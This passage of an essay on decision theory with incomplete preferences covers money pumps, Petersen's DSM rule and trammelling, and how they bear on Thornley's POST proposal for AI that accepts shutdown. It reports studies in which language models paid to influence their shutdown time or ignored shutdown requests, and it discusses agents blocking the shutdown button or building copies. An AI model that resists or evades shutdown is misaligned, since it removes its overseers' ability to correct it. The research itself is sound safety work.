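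Sophisticated agents don't need that condition, but they do need DSM. Strong Maximality with backward induction is not enough, even if the agent handles ties by working through each possible choice separately and comparing the results. In the drinks example, you can take tea now or move on to a choice between cocoa and coffee. You would choose cocoa over coffee, so the choice now seems to be between tea and cocoa, and either is acceptable. But if you compare all three plans together, Strong Maximality eliminates tea. Backward induction removes coffee before you can compare it with tea, so you no longer have a reason to reject tea.

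Petersen traces the problem to Strong Maximality's lack of a property called Set Expansion. A rule has this property if, whenever two options are both acceptable in a small set, enlarging the set leaves either both acceptable or neither. Tea and cocoa are both acceptable as a pair, but only cocoa remains acceptable when you add coffee. Likewise, for the egg owner, the album and the soured egg are both acceptable as a pair, but only the album remains acceptable when you add the egg. Backward induction with DSM keeps these comparisons, and Petersen proves that it leads to a strongly maximal outcome under certainty and remains consistent under uncertainty.

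There is little to prove for resolute agents, because they stick to a plan that was acceptable when they made it. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Petersen's later article for *Theory and Decision*, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, characterises the most permissive preference-based rule of this kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

### Should a lost option matter?

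These results don't refute Gustafsson, because both rules violate Decision-Tree Separability. Suppose two people each own the album, but one inherited it and the other swapped the egg for it. A dealer offers each of them the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. They have the same preferences and the same options, and neither can get the egg without paying the dollar. Under DSM, the person who inherited the album may accept, but the person who swapped must refuse. This violates separability, which implies that whatever is rational for one is rational for the other.

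Gustafsson considers two defences of the refusal. One is forward induction, in which you interpret your present situation on the assumption that your earlier choices were rational. Giving up the egg made sense only if you were going to keep the album, so you keep it. The other is the Conservative Approach, on which you stick to your plan unless you prefer to leave it. If you planned to swap and keep the album, you don't prefer the soured egg at node 2, so you carry on as planned. Gustafsson objects that both approaches honour a sunk cost, because they make your present choice depend on an option you no longer have.

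Still, Gustafsson grants that the Conservative Approach would block the argument for Completeness if rationality required it. An owner who planned to refuse all four offers would never prefer to leave that plan, and would keep the egg without paying. The approach doesn't protect circular preferences in this way. In the Upfront Money Pump, the professor would abandon a plan to keep A because they prefer C at the last node, a plan to get C because they prefer B at the node before, and a plan to get B because they prefer A− at the start. So a defender of gaps can adopt the approach without having to defend circular preferences too.

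If rationality permits but does not require the Conservative Approach, leaving the plan is also permissible, and an owner at node 4 could still take the soured album without choosing irrationally. A full reply to Gustafsson therefore needs an explanation of why leaving the plan would be a mistake.

The comparison with sunk costs is not quite fair. Someone who sits through a terrible film because the ticket was expensive would prefer to leave, whereas under DSM the past affects a choice only when the agent has no preference between the remaining options. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, argues that a rational analysis of incomplete preferences helps explain the sunk-cost effect and other behaviour that psychologists usually treat as anomalous.

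But this doesn't explain why the owner at node 2 should refuse the soured egg. They don't prefer the album, and refusing won't bring back the original egg. The rule helps earlier, because an owner who can rely on their later choices doesn't have to pay the dealer at the start of the Precaution Money Pump. Whether that past benefit gives them a reason to follow the rule at node 2 is an old question about plans and promises, which neither Petersen's theorems nor the money pump settles.

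You might try to avoid the conflict with separability by redescribing the outcomes. Perhaps the owner dislikes having a soured egg when they could have had the original, and so prefers the album at node 2. Gustafsson replies that if we could divide outcomes as finely as we liked, we could excuse any sequence of choices, including the professor's. Gustafsson thinks we should treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, and that rationality requires indifference between a soured egg and a soured egg you could have avoided.

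### Rational agents and actual ones

Thornley can leave much of this unresolved, because the 2023 policy was part of an argument about what AI systems will do. Writers on AI safety had often appealed to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available one. They inferred that sufficiently advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility, since such systems would avoid those strategies.

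Thornley checked the theorems that people cited and found that none of them proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, links the axioms to expected utility and doesn't involve exploitation. Dutch-book theorems concern sure losses, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

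That leaves money-pump arguments, which rest on contestable premises like separability. To block the inference about AI, Thornley needs to show only that an agent could keep its gaps, follow a rule like DSM and avoid the loss. Even if Gustafsson is right that such an agent would be irrational, it would not lose money, so the threat of exploitation would not push it towards complete preferences. Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also rejects the argument that advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if they maximise expected utility.

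This shows that capable agents can have preferential gaps, but not that anyone will build such agents or that their gaps would persist through training. Petersen's rule might also make an agent behave increasingly as if its preferences were complete, which would matter for Thornley's shutdown proposal.

### Gaps and gambles

Gaps also cause a problem that no money pump reveals. Suppose the egg's owner ranks gambles by their expected scores, and can have either a coin toss between the egg and the album or a painting that scores (70, 70). The coin toss has an expected score of (75, 75), so they prefer it, although they prefer neither the egg nor the album to the painting. This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Harvey Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative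 Dominance* (2023) proves that this principle conflicts with Independence whenever preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. Lederman gives up Independence.

Francis and Gustafsson discuss a related conflict in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025). A coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The left box then offers the same chances of slightly better prizes, which seems a good reason to prefer it. Yet however the coin lands, the owner has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. Francis and Gustafsson argue that rationality still requires the owner to prefer the left box. An agent with complete preferences never faces this conflict.

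## Whether the gaps last, and their use in AI that accepts shutdown

Even if an agent can keep its gaps without losing money, it might do better without them. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue that gaps make an agent miss gains, and that an agent able to bind itself in advance would therefore complete its preferences.

### A contract about pizza

In their example, John and David share a pizza and can sometimes swap it for one with a different topping. They swap only if both prefer the new topping, so the pair behaves like one agent with two valuations.

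| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, even though swapping to anchovy and then to pepperoni would have got them the topping they both prefer.

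Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract under which each gives up that veto. The pair then has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. This could be a bad deal for David if chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni come up more often than chances to swap mushroom for anchovy. So each instead gives up the veto with some probability, and they set the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before.

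To put numbers on this, suppose that they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. There are 125 equally likely sequences of offers. If John always gives up the veto and David does so with probability 7/9, the expected results are:

| Final topping | Sequences, with vetoes | Sequences, with contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 1 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 13 | 7 |
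| Pepperoni | 29 | 35 |
| Anchovy | 21 | 21 |
| Sausage | 61 | 61 |

The contract turns six mushroom pizzas into pepperoni and changes nothing else. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent can gain in this way whenever it prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. The egg, the soured egg and the album are an example. In their view, only an agent that already maximises a utility function has nothing to gain from such a contract.

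They admit it is odd that John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign. This makes more sense if the planning comes from outside, such as from a designer or a training process that shapes a short-sighted agent.

Thornley replied that the argument applies only to agents with gaps that follow a "myopic veto rule". An agent that compares whole plans would accept the anchovy if it knew that pepperoni came next, so a contract could not improve its choices. Wentworth objected that agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that they can assign probabilities to the offers and compare the resulting lotteries.

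This answer works, but it has a drawback. In the pizza example, the contract raises each diner's expected utility from about 3.02 to 3.07, so an agent that compares policies would reject the veto rule and adopt either the contract's policy or another that no policy beats. The agent then has no reason to sign a contract, but it may act as if it had signed one.

Thornley also pointed out that a short-sighted agent doesn't notice the gains it misses, so missing them gives it no reason to change. A designer would notice, but completing the agent's preferences helps only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, choosing the album leads to an offer of the egg plus a dollar, and in the other, choosing the egg leads to an offer of the album plus a dollar. An agent that can't see ahead and chooses the egg with probability p misses the better version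 of its choice with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is.

Thornley conceded a related problem. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, because if those changed, they would later make choices they now disprefer. But an agent with a gap between two options prefers neither, so turning the gap into a preference would not lead it to pick an option it now disprefers to the other. It may therefore not mind losing the gap, and Thornley had no firm solution.

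### How far choices can close a gap

Gaps might also disappear through what Petersen calls "trammelling". An agent that follows DSM must consider the options it has passed up, so over many choices the set of options it may pick from could shrink until it acts as if its preferences were complete. How much this happens depends on what the agent knows about its decision tree.

Petersen and Eric Chen argue in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that there is no trammelling if the agent knows the decision tree, including the probabilities of any chance events. They imagine a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to choose either at the start. The agent's plans cover every contingency, so its later choices only carry out one of the plans that were acceptable from the beginning.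 This is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

Petersen proves results for agents that discover new branches as they go. For example, the egg's owner might expect a single choice between egg and album, and take the album. The dealer then comes back unexpectedly.

If the dealer offers the original egg for free, the decision tree gets larger but contains no new outcomes. The owner may still choose either, and Petersen proves that this holds whenever the available outcomes stay the same.

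If the dealer instead offers the egg minus a dollar, there is a new outcome. Petersen extends DSM to such cases with a rule against picking something when you knew you could have had something better. The owner knew they could have the original egg, so they must now keep the album. They still have no preference between the album and the soured egg, but they are no longer free to choose the soured egg, a restriction called trammelling.

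Petersen shows that there is a limit to how far the agent's free choice can shrink. Suppose the outcomes fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. Then the agent always stays free to choose among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. It can still choose the best outcome in each class, because it has not passed up a better one.

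This guarantee protects only the choice between the best egg and the best album, not between inferior versions of them. It also requires comparability to be transitive. The egg's owner doesn't meet this condition, because they can compare the egg with the egg minus $60, and the egg minus $60 with the album, but not the egg with the album. An agent can meet it more easily if it never compares outcomes with different shutdown times, however much they differ in other ways.

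### What the agent does after picking a plan

In the comments on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that an agent following DSM picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan, so the trammelling happens all at once. If nobody presses the shutdown button in that plan, the agent may actively stop people from pressing it, and it is no comfort that the agent could have picked another plan.

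Petersen answered that being chosen doesn't make an option the only permissible one. If A is an egg, A+ is the egg with an added dollar, and B is an album, an agent with a gap might choose B from the three one time and A+ the next. An agent indifferent between A+ and B would have to choose B+, a sweetened album, over A+, but an agent with a gap might not, so no single complete ranking predicts its choices from both sets.

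Petersen also said that permissibility matters for shutdown because an agent that regards several shutdown times as permissible has no reason to make one of them more likely. But Petersen agreed that this isn't enough for an agent to accept shutdown, and had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it followed both DSM and the rest of Thornley's proposal.

Petersen and Wentworth were partly answering different questions. Petersen is right that the agent's choices across many possible situations don't fit a complete ranking. But an AI system might carry out one long plan in one deployment, and its operators would face the results of whichever plan it picked. By the end of the exchange, Wentworth had a more precise test. The test was whether a capable agent following DSM would refuse to make sacrifices to get the button pressed or left alone, while still making them to improve the outcome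 in either case.

Other critics see no point in building an agent with gaps. They argue that for any sequence of choices, you can find complete preferences that would have produced it, so you could build an agent with those preferences instead. It would be just as capable and wouldn't need a special rule like DSM. This is a fair objection to the idea that gaps make agents more capable, but it doesn't show that the simpler agent would be as safe, because the two could behave differently when offered a way to avoid shutdown. The objection also raises the worry that training will tend to find the simpler agent.

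### Why the shutdown problem calls for gaps

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley asks for agents that shut down when somebody presses a button, don't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The paper's first theorem shows why this is difficult.

Suppose an agent can leave the button alone, in which case there is a 50% chance that someone will press it. It could instead interfere and reduce the chance to 20%, or try to get the button pressed and raise it to 80%. If it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will interfere. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one. The proof assumes that the agent:

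- has transitive preferences that don't depend on which other options are available;
- prefers a higher chance of the better lottery;
- doesn't mind shifts in probability between lotteries it is indifferent between;
- uses backward induction; and
- doesn't care about tampering with the button as such.

An agent with complete preferences can avoid this result only if it is exactly indifferent between the two futures, and souring either one would then give it a preference. A preferential gap can remain after one future is soured, which is why Thornley wants agents to have gaps between futures with different shutdown times.

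*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) develops this into a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. A POST agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

We can rebuild the single-souring tree with such an agent. By default, it will shut down at step 10 with five coins, but it can press a button that delays shutdown and then choose between two other outcomes.

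| Choices | Shutdown | Coins |
|---|---|---|
| Don't press the delay button | Step 10 | 5 |
| Press it and keep running | Step 20 | 9 |
| Press it, then return to the earlier shutdown | Step 10 | 4 |

The agent prefers five coins to four at step 10, and has no preference between either of these and nine coins at step 20. DSM prevents it from ending up with four coins but allows it to press the delay button. After that, its only acceptable option is to keep running until step 20. It then acts as if it preferred to run for longer, much as Wentworth feared, although it has no such preference. Avoiding money pumps therefore does not by itself make an agent accept shutdown.

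Thornley's proposal also relies on Neutrality, a condition on choices where the agent is unsure when it will shut down. Roughly, a neutral agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability between trajectory lengths. Thornley proves that POST implies Neutrality, given some other conditions.

For example, an agent has to write a summary of a legal case. It has a 65% chance of shutting down early, with a summary that scores 3, and a 35% chance of shutting down late, with a summary that scores 9. It could spend time writing a script that changes these chances to 25% and 75%, but then its summary would score only 1 if it shut down early and 7 if it shut down late. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises the expected score writes it. A neutral agent doesn't, because the script makes the summary worse at each shutdown time.

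POST doesn't deal with every way of escaping control. If building other agents looked useful at every trajectory length, a POST agent would build them. In the discussion under *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes this but adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that the agent wouldn't go to extra trouble to hide what it was doing.

### Training agents to choose their shutdown time at random

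Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents to satisfy POST using a method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent repeats the same task many times, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same trajectory length. In the i-th run, the reward is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · (c/m),

where c is the agent's score, m is the highest score possible at the length it chose, k is the number of available lengths, n is how often it has already chosen that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the shorter of two lengths in both of its first two runs. In the third run, the reward for choosing it again is multiplied by 0.9, and the reward for choosing the longer one by about 1.11.

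Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended this to deep reinforcement learning and language models. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness as the agent's score divided by the highest score possible for the length it chose.

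In the reinforcement-learning experiments, agents collected coins on small grids that contained a button for delaying shutdown. Cullen and colleagues compared them with default agents, whose reward was simply their score. On grids they had not seen in training, agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, scored as follows:

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.000 | 0.667 |
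| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, default | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The DReST agents were more useful on this measure, which surprised the researchers. The default agents did better on the training grids, so the DReST agents' random choices may have helped prevent overfitting.

The results of the first version of the language-model experiments, from April 2026, turned out to depend partly on the order of the options in the prompts. In October, Cullen and colleagues published new results for four models with the order randomised. Each prompt let the model choose when to shut down and how good a piece of work to deliver. On 500 prompts about unfamiliar tasks, neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88 after DReST training, compared with at most 0.06 after default training. Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above. The models often chose the earlier shutdown even when the later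 one allowed a higher score, as you would expect from a gap but not from indifference.

Choices like the one about the script did not appear in training, so they are a harder test of whether this carries over. The table gives the percentage of answers in which a model paid to influence its shutdown time. In the low-gain test, paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test, default | Main test, DReST | Low-gain test, default | Low-gain test, DReST |
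|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST moved every model in the right direction, but on the main test all four still gave something up to influence shutdown about two-thirds of the time or more. The training doesn't seem to have just made their choices more random. They still took the action in at least 95% of cases when it improved their work and had no downside at either shutdown time, and two of them fell below 50% on the low-gain test, which randomness alone would not explain. The models are still far from satisfying Neutrality, and they were answering written questions, not controlling anything that could keep them running.

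Cullen and colleagues hope that POST can serve as a failsafe for agents that learn bad goals. That requires POST to be easier to instil than good goals. Thornley thinks it is, because how long an agent runs is easy to measure during training, but nobody has yet tested this comparison.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that POST imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. The usefulness score doesn't show this loss because it compares an agent only with others that run for the same time. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An agent that always chooses the long run gets 100 coins, while one that picks either run with equal probability averages 50.5. Both have a usefulness score of 1, and the difference in their average coins grows without limit as the long run becomes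 more valuable.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. That reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the agent tries to do well at each trajectory length but ignores its influence on how long it runs.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. A defender of POST can reply that in the coin example the agent chooses between two lengths with certainty, whereas a deployed agent would usually be unsure when someone will shut it down. A neutral agent would then work as well as it can for each possible shutdown time. Thornley argues that this would make it useful in the ordinary sense too, but Cullen and colleagues leave testing this for future work. Some loss is unavoidable, since the agent that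 refuses to write the script gives up 0.4 points of expected score. An agent that won't sacrifice anything for a longer run also loses whatever the longer run would have achieved.

Whether POST is worth that drawback depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad thinks Thornley's theorem doesn't settle this, because the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request would be evidence that continuing to operate is dangerous, and an agent that cares about human preferences would also prefer not to ignore it.

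*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, measured how current models respond to shutdown requests. The researchers inserted these requests into records of software tasks and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on a set of command-line tasks. Without a way to check the requests, that model's rate on the same set rose to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23.0%.

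On the command-line tasks, 39% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, and 22% put the task first. POST is meant to remove a preference for running longer, so it might help with the second group, but it would not stop an agent from mistaking a genuine request for a fake one.
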